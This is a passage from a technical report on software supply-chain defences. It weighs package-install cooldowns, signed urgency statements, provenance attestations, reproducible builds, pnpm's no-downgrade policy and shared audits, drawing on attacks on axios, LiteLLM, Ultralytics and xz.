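Human review limits how many fixes the team can expedite. *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports figures from a talk by the Debian developer Samuel Henrique. Of the 40,274 CVE entries published in 2024, Debian fixed 2,046 in its stable release. It issued 255 advisories, about five a week. Fixes for less severe flaws can wait up to two months for the next scheduled update. Only 56 of the year's entries were both relevant to Debian and listed in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be exploited. If a package registry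 had a similar ratio, a reviewer who could pick out the dangerous fixes in advance would handle about one a week. But picking them out is difficult, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it.

Drupal, the website system, once required a second person to check a publisher's claim that a release was a security fix. According to a message by dww from the Drupal 6 era, when a developer labelled a release "Security update", Drupal's own site prepared the release but did not publish it until the security team had verified that it fixed a security problem and that an announcement was ready. Every affected site then showed its owner a red warning. This process had an advantage over checking a fix after npm or PyPI has made it public, because attackers could not study the release while it awaited approval.

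### Three sources of urgency

A package tool could accept an urgency claim from the publisher, an advisory database, or an independent reviewer, who might work for the registry. These sources differ most in what an attacker who can already publish under the package's name would need in order to forge a claim from them.

| Source of the claim | What the attacker still needs | What delays an honest claim |
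|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Advisory database | An advisory that the database accepts | Writing and reviewing the advisory |
| Independent reviewer or registry | A reviewer who misses the malware, or the reviewer's key | Finding somebody to read the change within hours |

A publisher's signature shows only that somebody with the right key approved the claim. The axios attacker took over the lead maintainer's computer and could have used any signing key on it. The TanStack attacker published through the project's own release process and could have used any signing keys that process used. A signature would stop strangers from making claims in the maintainer's name. If the maintainer kept the signing key on a separate device, it would also stop a thief who had only a registry token. Otherwise, it adds almost no protection beyond requiring permission to publish.

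In the earlier model, a cooldown with a flag that only the publisher controls can be worse than no cooldown. Suppose maintainers remember to set the flag on 95% of urgent fixes, and attackers set it on every poisoned release. All the malware then skips the wait, and one urgent fix in 20 is still delayed. With a three-day cooldown, the expected loss against the slower attackers is 0.01025, compared with 0.01 for not waiting.

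Advisories are harder to forge, but people disagree about how much harder. In the comments on Brockmeier's cooldown article, one reader suggested letting a release through early if it came with a CVE entry. Another objected that anybody can issue CVEs. The first replied that a CVE is "a big flare" that an attacker might not want on a malicious upload. Requesting a CVE requires no special credentials. The requester is supposed to inform the software's developer first, but an attacker who has taken over the developer's accounts may receive that message.

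An attacker with a stolen GitHub account could also file an advisory in the project's own repository. GitHub's reviewers could confirm that the described flaw exists but miss unrelated malware in the fixed release.

William Woodruff's reply to the worry about forgery is similar to the "flare" argument, in that a false advisory draws scrutiny to the malicious release and so makes it likely that somebody will discover the attack sooner. This is persuasive for an attack like event-stream, which lasted 52 days because hardly anyone had reason to look, but weaker for malware that steals passwords on installation. Dependabot had spread the malicious axios release well before the first public warnings. If a false advisory had let that release past every cooldown, much of the damage would have happened before anyone scrutinized it.

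A short minimum wait for urgent releases, such as four hours, would make Woodruff's argument stronger. Four hours would have been enough for the registries to remove the poisoned axios and LiteLLM releases, though perhaps not TanStack's. For most fixes, a four-hour wait adds little risk compared with a three-day one. Attackers were using the WordPress flaw 90 minutes after the fix, however, so the owner of an exposed service would need a way to skip even this wait.

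### Exempting only the lowest fixed version

An attacker may be able to exploit a real advisory without forging one. In a case Woodruff describes, a maintainer releases version 1.2.4 to fix a real flaw, and an attacker then publishes a malicious 1.2.5. Both versions lack the original flaw. If a tool lifts the cooldown for any version that an advisory doesn't list as affected, it will let 1.2.5 through immediately and probably prefer it because it is newer.

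The exemption should therefore cover only the lowest fixed version. If 1.2.4 fixes a vulnerability in 1.2.3, the advisory is a reason to upgrade to 1.2.4 quickly, but 1.2.5 should still go through the normal cooldown. This rule also keeps the amount of new code small, much as Debian does by adding fixes to old versions.

A tool should take the fixed version from the advisory rather than infer it from the list of affected versions. If an advisory lists everything up to 1.2.3 as affected and names 2.0.0 as the fix, an attacker could publish 1.2.4. A tool that picks the lowest version outside the affected range would then choose the attacker's release.

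A package with several supported branches needs one exempt version for each branch. A project on Next.js 13 needs the fix for that branch, since moving to version 15 might break it. A project with no affected version installed needs no exemption.

The rule can delay a correction. If the fix in 1.2.4 turns out to be incomplete, users need 1.2.5 quickly, but tools won't treat 1.2.5 as urgent until the advisory in the database changes. That change needs as much checking as the original advisory, because otherwise an attacker could edit the version number in it. The rule also fails if the lowest fixed version is malicious.

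### A signed urgency statement

A machine-readable statement could combine the lowest-fixed-version rule with approval from more than one organisation. The format below is a proposal, as no package registry is known to have deployed such a format as of late 2026. The nearest precedents are Debian's signed advisories and Drupal's old review process.

| Field | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
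| Package | `example-parser` on npm | Another registry may have a package of the same name |
| Version | 1.2.4 | A later release may be malicious |
| File hash | SHA-256 checksum of the package file | Somebody may add or substitute a file |
| Advisory identifier | GitHub's number for the flaw | Others need a public reason that they can check |
| Expiry | 24 hours after signing | The signers may discover a mistake |
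| Signatures | Advisory database and independent reviewer | An attacker may control one account or key |

For PyPI, the statement would need a hash for each file in the release, because an attacker could otherwise add a malicious file after reviewers approved the version. The signers could renew the statement daily until ordinary cooldowns ended. If they found a mistake and stopped renewing it, a tool that missed the withdrawal notice would rely on the old statement for at most a day.

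Requiring several signatures is called threshold signing. Each tool would keep a list of accepted roles and their public keys, and would lift the cooldown only if at least two different roles had signed.

The publisher could request a statement, but the publisher's signature should not count towards the two required. If it did, an attacker who had stolen the publisher's key would need only one more. The two signers should also be independent in practice. GitHub runs both npm and the Advisory Database, so a single breach there might yield both signatures if npm acted as the reviewer. An outside foundation, a security company or a Linux distribution's security team would be a safer reviewer.

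Suppose a researcher privately reports a flaw in `example-parser` 1.2.3 on a Thursday. The maintainer drafts an advisory on GitHub, which assigns it an identifier, and sends the proposed fix to a reviewer. At 09:00 on Monday the maintainer publishes version 1.2.4 and the advisory. The reviewer checks that the published file matches the approved code and signs at 09:20. The advisory database confirms the flaw and the fixed version and signs at 11:00.

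At 13:00 on Monday, four hours after publication, an update bot finds 1.2.3 in a project's lockfile. It verifies both signatures, the hash and the expiry, then proposes 1.2.4 that day instead of on Thursday. Another project uses a version without the flaw, so its ordinary cooldown continues. Even if the reviewer had first seen the fix on Monday and taken until Tuesday afternoon to review it, the first project would have got the update almost two days early.

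In the hostile case, an attacker steals the maintainer's npm and GitHub accounts a month later. The attacker uses an AI model to find a real flaw in 1.2.4, then publishes 1.2.5, which fixes the flaw but also adds a dependency that steals passwords. The attacker then files an advisory that names 1.2.5 as the lowest fixed version.

Everything in the advisory is true. The database's reviewer can reproduce the flaw, confirm that 1.2.5 removes it and sign in good faith. The lowest-fixed-version rule doesn't help, so the outcome depends on what the review has to cover. A reviewer who compares the two versions will see a new dependency that the fix does not need, and can refuse to sign and report the release. The cooldown then keeps 1.2.5 out while npm investigates. But a reviewer who checked only that the flaw was gone would sign, and every project that trusted the statement would get the malware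 sooner.

This attack depends on finding a new flaw in a popular package, and the flood of valid reports that maintainers now receive suggests that such flaws have become much easier to find. Even if the signers refuse to sign, the flaw is now public, and the real maintainers have to regain their accounts before they can publish a clean fix.

### When a second signature is worth the delay

Requiring a second signature makes forgery harder, but fewer urgent fixes get approved in time. The table adds invented figures to the earlier example, with a three-day cooldown and the slower attackers. It assumes that the database signs 60% of urgent fixes in time and that the reviewer signs 80% of those in time. It also assumes that the reviewer wrongly approves one in ten of the poisoned releases that have an accepted advisory.

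| Signatures required | Poisoned releases with an accepted advisory | Urgent fixes let through | Poisoned releases let through | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database only | 5% | 60% | 5% | 0.00345 |
| Database and reviewer | 5% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.00365 |
| Database only | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.0075 |
| Database and reviewer | 50% | 48% | 5% | 0.00405 |

The second signature does slightly more harm than good if attackers rarely get a false or misleading advisory accepted, but it cuts the loss by almost half if they succeed half the time. At that success rate, an exemption that relied on the database alone would be worse than a plain cooldown, which has a loss of 0.006.

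There is little evidence that attackers forge advisories, which for now favours the simpler system, without a second signature. But attackers have had little reason to forge them, because few package managers lift a cooldown for an advisory. The case for a second signature will grow if more tools lift cooldowns this way.

Against the faster attackers, none of these four arrangements works better than installing releases immediately, because too many fixes still don't get the exemption. In that case, hiring more reviewers would help more than requiring more signatures.

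### Queues at the advisory databases

The teams that run the databases were struggling with their existing work in 2026. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* reports that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still fell behind. That is about 350 a week, compared with the five a week that Debian's security team typically issued in 2024.

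Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 by May, according to *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a briefing from the security vendor Pixee. The briefing also reports that review times increased from days to weeks, whereas Segal and colleagues had found a median of less than a day in earlier data.

GitHub can assign CVE identifiers on request, but these requests have their own queue. In June, Brabandt (2026), in *How to request CVE numbers?*, described waiting up to three weeks for an identifier. In the same discussion, Bull (2026) reported GitHub staff as saying that they were working through a backlog after their busiest month ever. An exemption that required a CVE identifier could therefore arrive long after a seven-day cooldown had ended.

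Urgency statements can avoid this queue by using GitHub's advisory identifier. A commenter who handles vulnerabilities in the packaging system Flatpak says, in response to the Brockmeier article about Debian, that GitHub automatically assigns this identifier to a draft advisory. The CVE number can be added later as another name for the same flaw. However, someone still has to review the advisory.

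Other organisations that assign CVE identifiers have also reached their limits. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October 2026, citing volunteer burnout from a surge in AI-generated reports. If such a team were one of only two signers, a pause like this would put every urgent fix back under the ordinary cooldown for almost three weeks. A tool could instead accept any two signatures from a list of four or five independent organisations. The list should stay short because each added organisation gives attackers another target.

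Pixee reports that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) reorganised its work around triage on 15 April and stopped adding details to every entry. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's CVE count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, about two and a half times the total for 2024. A tool that waits for the NVD to describe a flaw before treating the fix as urgent might wait indefinitely.

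MITRE, the organisation that maintains the CVE list, acknowledged in November that 87% of its own recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An urgency statement therefore needs its own signing time, and tools should not calculate its expiry from the CVE record.

### Silent fixes and the signal to attackers

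Faster databases would not help when a maintainer fixes a flaw quietly, because the signers would have no request to approve. A reviewer could use an AI model to search ordinary releases for unannounced fixes, but publishing the results would reveal what the maintainer had tried to keep quiet.

Attackers can also use any public urgency signal to choose which release to study. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the researchers picked out the security fixes before giving them to the AI agents. On a registry with thousands of releases a day, an urgency statement would identify such fixes for every attacker.

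Marking a release urgent protects projects that act on the signal but can raise the risk for the rest. Suppose attackers break into 2% of affected projects in the three days after a fix is released without the signal, but 5% of those still exposed in the three days after an urgent one. If the projects that act on the signal all avoid break-ins, the total number of break-ins falls only if more than 60% of projects act on it. Automatic updates would make that share easier to reach, whereas a notice that developers have to act on by hand might leave more projects worse off.

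Preparing a release in private before announcing it reduces the attackers' head start. Debian sometimes holds back a finished security update for a week or more so that other vendors can prepare their own fixes. A maintainer could similarly finish the review in private, then publish the release, advisory and urgency statement together. But this works only while nobody else has found the flaw. When several people with similar AI tools are searching the same code, each day spent collecting signatures gives one of them more time to find the flaw and attack.

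## What provenance and reproducible builds prove about a new release

A reviewer who approves an urgent fix usually reads source code, but projects install a package file built from it, so the reviewer needs evidence that the two match. A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build process produced a file. A build is reproducible if independent parties can repeat it from the same source and get an identical file. Software can check both within minutes or hours of a release, but neither shows that the source code is safe.

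### How trusted publishing works

A maintainer who publishes by hand uses a password or a long-lived token, and a thief can use either from anywhere. Trusted publishing replaces them with a credential that lasts for minutes. For a project that builds on GitHub and publishes to PyPI, it works as follows:

1. The maintainer registers one repository and one workflow file with PyPI as the package's trusted publisher.
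2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow, and the branch or tag.
3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the registration.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

Short-lived publishing tokens give little protection if the attacker is already inside the workflow. The TanStack attacker read one from the build machine's memory and used it straight away.

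Older tokens also keep working after a maintainer registers a trusted publisher, unless the maintainer revokes them. npm and Rust's registry let maintainers block all token uploads for a package. Santos-Grueiro tested this setting on the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks. It would have blocked the 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 published from a maintainer's account.

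### What an attestation records and how an installer checks it

The workflow can use the same kind of identity token to sign a file it builds. It calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. It then creates a temporary signing key and sends the public half to Sigstore, a free signing service, along with the identity token. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that workflow. The workflow signs a statement containing the hash, records the signature in a public log and discards the key.

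On npm, the signed statement includes the source commit and the build workflow. PyPI's usual attestation identifies only the workflow that published the file, and the commit is in the certificate instead.

An installer that checks the attestation has four things to do:

1. Calculate the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the signed one.
2. Check the signature, and check that Sigstore issued the certificate.
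3. Confirm from the public log that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid.
4. Compare the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones it expects for this package.

The fourth check matters most, because an attacker can get a valid attestation for malware built in their own repository. The installer has to get the expected repository from a source other than the attestation, such as earlier releases or a lockfile. Python's newer lockfile format can record it.

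The comparison also has to ignore harmless changes. Santos-Grueiro examined 165 packages with at least two releases signed this way and compared each release's certificate with the previous one. Comparing the full identity raised at least one alert for 75.8% of the packages, largely because the certificate names the Git branch or tag and many projects create a new tag for every release. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and still checking the branch for projects that release from maintenance branches.

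### How an independent rebuild works

An attestation is only as reliable as the machine that built the file, and a rebuild checks that machine's output. Somebody else fetches the source commit, installs the same versions of the build tools, runs the same build and compares the result's hash with that of the published file. If the hashes match, everything in the file came from the source and the tools.

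Builds that nobody has tampered with often fail this test, because one different byte gives a completely different hash. Archive formats such as zip and tar store each file's modification time, so running the same build twice can produce two different archives. A build tool may also list a folder's files in a different order on another machine and pack them in that order. Two versions of a compiler can turn the same line of source into different machine instructions.

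Developers can remove most of these differences by setting every timestamp to a fixed value, sorting the files and pinning tool versions. npm's packing command already gives every file the same date in 1985. The remaining differences on npm tend to come from tools that translate or bundle the code before packing. Python packages range from plain copies of source files to compiled programs with a separate build for each operating system, and a rebuilder has to reproduce each of those builds.

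Go's toolchain, which includes its compiler and related programs, is the clearest success for reproducible builds. Nesbitt cites it as a case where independent rebuilds check the published files. Since version 1.21, released in 2023, anyone can build the toolchain from source on any supported system and get the same result. The Go team writes its own compiler and removed the build's reliance on the local machine's C compiler. Few npm maintainers have that much control, because their builds depend on dozens of other people's tools.

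Google's OSS Rebuild, launched in July 2025, tries to reproduce package builds without the maintainers' help. It works out how a package on npm, PyPI or Rust's registry was probably built, repeats the build and compares the result with the published package. The comparison ignores differences, such as archive compression, that don't affect the installed code. If the contents match, OSS Rebuild publishes its own signed attestation. At launch it had done so for thousands of packages, a small fraction of the millions on those registries. That count excludes failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often rebuilds succeed on npm or PyPI.

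A rebuild can reproduce malware if it uses the same compromised tool as the original build. Nesbitt warns that pinning a build action to one version is not enough if the action downloads a script that somebody can change. If an attacker changes the script to insert malware and the rebuilder's machine downloads it too, both builds will contain the malware and their hashes may match.

### Ultralytics

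The attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, came in two waves in December 2024. In the first, the attacker poisoned a cache used by the project's release workflow. The workflow then built malware into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and published them with genuine attestations. An installer that checked the hash, signature, repository and workflow would have accepted both versions. Rebuilding either version from the same commit with an empty cache would have produced a different file.

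For the second wave, the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. These versions lacked the attestations that earlier releases had, so a simple check for missing attestations would have flagged them. Nesbitt notes that the first wave's attestations later helped investigators find where the compromise had happened.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new pipeline and began publishing attestations. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the new pipeline has stronger security gates. On 21 October an attacker used that pipeline to publish a poisoned release, version 1.107.0.

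*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key for an internal tool that somebody committed to a public repository in May. The team removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to get a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then stole two engineers' tokens. The attacker sought approval for a change that would make the release pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction blocking the change and push it.

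A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week the team was publishing fixes more often than usual, so it had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang adds that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

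The release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM's staff had got it frozen by 13:23, so even a two-hour cooldown would have been just long enough to avoid it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a count of about 49,000 downloads by the security company Wiz.

According to Gradle's *Let's Talk About Black October* (2026), the provenance looked legitimate and accurately recorded the source as a malicious fork, a copy of the project that the attacker controlled. An installer that checked for valid provenance would therefore have accepted the release unless it also required the source to be LiteLLM's own repository.

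A comparison with the public source would also have exposed the attack, though it would have turned up some harmless differences too. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) compares the release's source archive with LiteLLM's Git history. The release's tag pointed to the wrong commit, whose project file gave the version as 1.108.0. The archive matched a later commit except for five edited files. Four of the edits added a harmless line that legitimate releases also had. The fifth set the build tool to include an extra folder, which held the malware. The folder was missing from the source archive and the public repository, but its three files were in all seven builds for Linux, macOS and Windows.

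Requiring an exact match would also have rejected LiteLLM's legitimate releases, because of the readme lines. A tool that ignored edits already seen in earlier releases would have left a reviewer one suspicious line to read.

### The xz backdoor

The malicious maintainer of xz put the backdoor's payload in the Git repository, disguised as test data. The build instructions that activated it were only in the release archives, as Nesbitt recounts from the original disclosure in March 2024. A reviewer who read the tagged source would not have seen those instructions.

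Whether a rebuild would have revealed the backdoor depends on the source files it used. Linux distributions often build from the release archive. An honest rebuilder who started from the same archive would have reproduced the backdoored program and reported a match, so Debian's new requirement that independent builders can reproduce a package would not have stopped the backdoor. Recreating the archive from Git would have revealed the extra instructions, but C projects often ship generated files that are not in Git, so a reviewer would have had to pick out the malicious lines from many ordinary differences.

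Provenance would have been little help here. The attacker was an authorised maintainer who made and signed the archives by hand, so a missing build attestation was normal for the project.

| Release | Evidence missing that earlier releases had | Recorded source is unexpected | Differs from a clean build of the project's Git source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first wave | No | No | Yes |
| Ultralytics, second wave | Yes | Nothing to compare | Almost certainly |
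| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| xz | No | Nothing to compare | Yes, among harmless differences |

### A policy that refuses weaker evidence

In November 2025 pnpm added an optional policy called `no-downgrade`. It ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, then releases with provenance alone, then releases with neither. pnpm refuses to install a release that ranks lower than any earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro measured what the policy would have caught and what it gets wrong.

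The study measured how often the policy blocks installs, using pnpm 10.29.3 and the latest versions of 1,000 of the most downloaded npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The policy blocked 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In a second sample of 1,000 recently updated packages, taken a week later, it blocked 9.2%.

One legitimate security fix caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. In June 2023 the maintainers of semver, a package for comparing version numbers, released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a flaw. In July a maintainer applied the same fix to the older 6.x line and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance. When the policy is enabled, pnpm rejects 6.3.1 as a "possible package takeover". Of the 4,516 public repositories that enable the policy, 994 have had to exempt that version.

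The policy can delay a fix longer than a cooldown would. On 29 April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, which generates identifiers, fixed a vulnerability in three older release lines. They published two of the fixes through their trusted publisher but published the third, 13.0.1, by hand, so pnpm blocked it. On 4 May they released that fix again through the trusted publisher, as 13.0.2. A project on version 13 with this policy waited five days, whereas a three-day cooldown would have let the fix through on 2 May.

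To measure the benefit, the study replayed the policy on the 12 reconstructed attacks. The policy refused 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all from the five attacks on packages that had published evidence before. It could not catch the other 24 because their packages had no earlier evidence to compare them with.

Santos-Grueiro also tested three alternatives. One compares a release only with earlier releases on its own maintenance line, such as 6.x. In the other two, a package would declare at the registry either which repositories may publish it or which lines are published by hand. The table shows how each alternative handles the installs that fail and the malicious releases that pnpm refuses. A range reflects two ways of treating releases that the rule would have refused earlier.

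| Policy | Popular installs still failing, of 16 | Recently updated installs still failing, of 76 | Malicious releases refused, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule | 16 | 76 | 17 |
| Compare within each line | 2 | 31 | 14 |
| Declare the publishing repositories | 16 | 70–75 | 17 |
| Declare which lines are manual | 2 | 37–43 | 14–15 |

No option separates legitimate fixes from attacks. Comparing releases within each release line lets semver 6.3.1 through, but also the attacker's axios 0.30.4, because the maintainers had published 0.30.3 by hand from the same account. Declaring the repositories could stop the other 24 releases only by blocking every release without evidence, which would also have blocked 367 of 874 legitimate releases in the periods around the attacks.

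Users can exempt releases above a chosen age, and even a one-day limit removed all 16 failures among popular packages. The exemption helps with old fixes such as semver's, but the policy still checks urgent fixes because they are new. Newer versions of pnpm sometimes avoid a failure by falling back to an older version of the dependency, as pnpm 12.9.1 did in 13 of the test installs. This fallback can silently skip a fix.

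The policy may also be less effective against attackers who expect it than the 17 refusals suggest. In 15 of those cases, the attacker had enough access to add the missing evidence. In 13 cases, provenance from any repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks only whether provenance exists.

### When a missing attestation is informative

If a package never publishes attestations, an installer can't use their absence to distinguish a poisoned release from an honest one. The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 had no attestations, but neither did any earlier LiteLLM release. In September, a LiteLLM release without attestations would have been a warning sign.

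Suppose that 1 release in 10,000 is poisoned, as in the earlier example, and that 99% of a package's legitimate releases carry an attestation. In the study's census of npm malware, the policy would have refused at most 507 malicious versions, while attackers published 119 through the projects' own trusted publishers. TanStack's 84 versions probably account for most of those 119. Based on these counts, suppose also that a fifth of poisoned releases carry the usual evidence.

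A release without its usual attestation then has about a 1 in 126 chance of being poisoned. That is nearly 80 times the starting rate and justifies a closer look, although the release is still very likely not poisoned. A release with the attestation has about a 1 in 50,000 chance. A three-day cooldown brought the chance down to 1 in 100,000.

An attestation therefore provides modest reassurance, and would provide less if attackers adapted. If 60% of poisoned releases carried the usual evidence, the chance that a release with that evidence was poisoned would be about 1 in 16,500, not much better than having no evidence.

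### How many packages have evidence

Many packages still publish no attestations. The shares below come from three samples that Santos-Grueiro collected in September 2026, pooled for each registry.

| | Popular packages with signed provenance or attestations | Randomly chosen packages |
|---|---|---|
| npm | 51% | 26% |
| PyPI | 48% | 26% |

The samples include only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so coverage across each full registry is probably lower. Attacked packages had evidence less often than the popular ones. In the npm census, 17.5% of the poisoned packages had published provenance or used a trusted publisher before the attack. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns dominate the census.

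Packages that start publishing evidence usually continue. Of 188 packages that had ever included it in a stable release, 19 (10.1%) later published a stable release without it. But a fix for an old version is the kind of release that a maintainer might make by hand. All 16 popular installs that failed involved build, lint or test tools, so the policy's mistakes also affected tools that a team needs before it can ship anything.

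### Whether build evidence could justify a shorter wait

The evidence makes a short cooldown more attractive for routine updates. A one-day cooldown missed only five of the 41 malicious releases, and pnpm's policy refused all five. Together they would have blocked all 41, while delaying most fixes by six days less than a seven-day cooldown. This result is encouraging, but it rests on very little data because the five releases came from only two attacks.

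Before lifting the cooldown for an urgent fix, a tool could require an attestation as well as an advisory for every package. Or it could require attestations only from packages that normally publish them, and rely on the advisory alone for the rest.

The table compares these rules using the earlier model's three-day cooldown and slower attackers. As before, the advisory database approves 60% of urgent fixes in time. The other values are assumptions: half of packages normally publish attestations, a fifth of the poisoned releases of those packages have an attestation, and their maintainers publish a tenth of their fixes by hand.

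| Condition for lifting the cooldown | Loss if 5% of poisoned releases have an accepted advisory | Loss if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.0035 | 0.0075 |
| Advisory, and an attestation from every package | 0.0047 | 0.0051 |
| Advisory, and an attestation where the package normally has one | 0.0034 | 0.0059 |

Requiring attestations from every package adds considerable loss while false advisories are rare, because it leaves half of all projects' fixes waiting. The third rule adds almost no loss in that case. If attackers learned to get false advisories accepted, that rule would still keep the loss slightly below the 0.006 of a plain cooldown. A missing attestation is therefore a better reason to refuse an exemption than a present one is to grant it.

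A matching rebuild from the project's own repository is stronger evidence than an attestation. Requiring one would have ruled out the poisoned Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases, each of which passed, or could have passed, at least one attestation check. But the rebuild has to finish in time to help with an urgent fix. Attestations arrive with the release, while a rebuilder needs a working recipe for the package and may need several operating systems. A maintainer who expects to publish urgent fixes could prepare that recipe in advance and ask an outside organisation to test it on routine releases.

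Even a perfect rebuild would match if an attacker committed malware openly to the repository. The LiteLLM attacker had owner-level access to every repository and could have tried that. So build evidence cannot justify skipping the wait unless someone has also reviewed the source change. A matching rebuild would then show that the package contains the code the reviewer read, and the wait for an urgent fix could shrink from days to the hours needed for the review and rebuild.

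## Shared audits as a substitute for waiting

A review of a source change helps other projects only if they can find out that it took place and what it covered. A cooldown leaves no such record. Willison (2026) calls cooldowns probably the best current defence, but describes them as waiting in the hope that somebody else will spot the attack. After waiting three days, a project knows only that the release is still on the registry, not how many people, if any, have read the new code.

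In a shared audit, a named person or organisation publishes which release they examined and what they looked for. Other projects can then rely on that audit, even if the release is only hours old. The two systems described here, cargo-vet and cargo-crev, are both for the programming language Rust, whose packages are called crates.

### How cargo-vet records an audit

Mozilla developed cargo-vet to check that someone trusted has audited each of a project's dependencies. If an audit is missing, the check fails and the tool lists the code that still needs one.

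Each audit certifies that a crate meets certain criteria, two of which Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines. A crate is `safe-to-run` if developers can compile and test it without surprises, such as code that reads unrelated files, contacts untrusted servers or mines cryptocurrency. To be `safe-to-deploy`, it must also not introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input. Neither criterion requires a full review of the program's logic or a check that a security fix works. An audit can therefore replace a cooldown as protection against malware, but it does not show that a fix is complete.

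An auditor can certify a whole version or only the changes between two versions, which cargo-vet calls a delta. Mozilla's *Recording Audits* shows how a project lists both kinds in a shared file. If one person audits version 1.4.2 in full and another audits the changes from it to 1.4.3, then 1.4.3 counts as audited. Auditors can also record a violation when a version fails a criterion, and cargo-vet then rejects that version.

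Auditing only the changes between versions saves a lot of reading. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, a developer has to read 2,033 lines to audit a new crate but only ten to audit a small update to another. cargo-vet looks for the smallest set of changes from a version that somebody has already audited, including versions audited by other organizations. In the same example, importing Mozilla's audits reduces the 2,033 lines to 17.

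A project imports audits by adding the web address of another organisation's audit file to its settings. Mozilla does this for Firefox with audits from Google and several other organisations. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that a project cannot import audits that the other organisation has itself imported, so if Google relied on a third company's audits, Firefox would not automatically rely on them too.

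cargo-vet also has exemptions, but there the word means dependencies that a project uses without an audit. When developers set up the tool, it exempts everything they already use. Mozilla's *FAQ* says this lets them get started quickly and reduce the list later. A project can therefore pass the check on its first day although nobody has audited any of its dependencies.

### cargo-crev's web of trust

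cargo-crev is built around individual reviewers instead of organisations. Each reviewer generates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses the private one to sign reviews. According to cargo-crev's *Glossary*, reviewers can also sign statements that they trust one another, and the tool follows these statements from person to person. If Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Carol's reviews can count for Alice even if Alice has never heard of her.

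| | cargo-vet | cargo-crev |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for a release | An organisation, in a file it publishes | An individual, in a signed review |
| Whose audits count | Those of organisations the project has chosen | Those of anyone the chain of trust reaches |
| How an audit identifies the code | Usually by version number | By a signed checksum of the package's contents |
| What a forger needs | Access to a trusted organisation's audit file | A trusted reviewer's key, or the trust of somebody in the network |

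A web of trust can draw on more reviewers, which matters when a fix needs attention within hours, but it is harder to judge. According to Crev's documentation, how to calculate trust across the wider network is an open question. An attacker who won over one careless member might gain the trust of many people who never chose to rely on that member. For a rule that lets new code in automatically, cargo-vet's direct relationships are safer, although cargo-crev's signed checksums identify the code more reliably.

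### A twelve-line fix with two audits

The following proposal combines those two features. Suppose a maintainer publishes version 1.4.3 of a package at 09:00 on Monday, changing twelve lines of 1.4.2 to fix a flaw. Two organisations compare the published files and each signs an audit attestation, one at 10:00 and the other at 11:30. Each attestation lists both versions, the hash of each file, the criteria and the auditor.

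A project that uses 1.4.2 normally waits three days. Its policy lifts the cooldown if all of the following are true:

1. The hash of 1.4.2 in the project's lockfile matches the version from which the auditors started.
2. Two organisations on the project's list have signed audits of the change, and no organisation on the list has recorded a violation.
3. Both audits give the same hash for 1.4.3, and the file the tool has downloaded matches it.
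4. Any other new release that comes in with 1.4.3 has its own audits or has passed its own cooldown.

The project can install the fix at 11:30 on Monday instead of on Thursday. If any condition fails, the ordinary cooldown continues.

This policy does not need an advisory, because the auditors certify that a change is harmless, not that it is urgent. It could therefore help with the many fixes that maintainers publish before disclosing the flaw, which an advisory-based exemption misses. The auditors would have to review ordinary releases just as quickly, because attackers could otherwise infer from a fast audit that a release contains a security fix and study it.

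The median security release mentioned earlier changes 134 lines, compared with twelve in this example, so it takes longer to review and a malicious line is easier to miss.

### What the auditors assume about 1.4.2

Both audits cover only the change from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3. If an attacker had hidden malware in 1.4.2, it would still be in 1.4.3, and both auditors could honestly sign. A project that already runs 1.4.2 has that problem whether or not it updates. But a project still on 1.3.9, or one installing the package for the first time, would take in all the unaudited code at once.

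Such a project needs a full audit of 1.4.2 or a chain of audits from a version it already trusts. Without either, it could accept 1.4.2 because that version has been public for months, and rely on the audits only for the twelve new lines. This is weaker than a full audit, but it gives at least as much assurance about the old code as an ordinary cooldown does.

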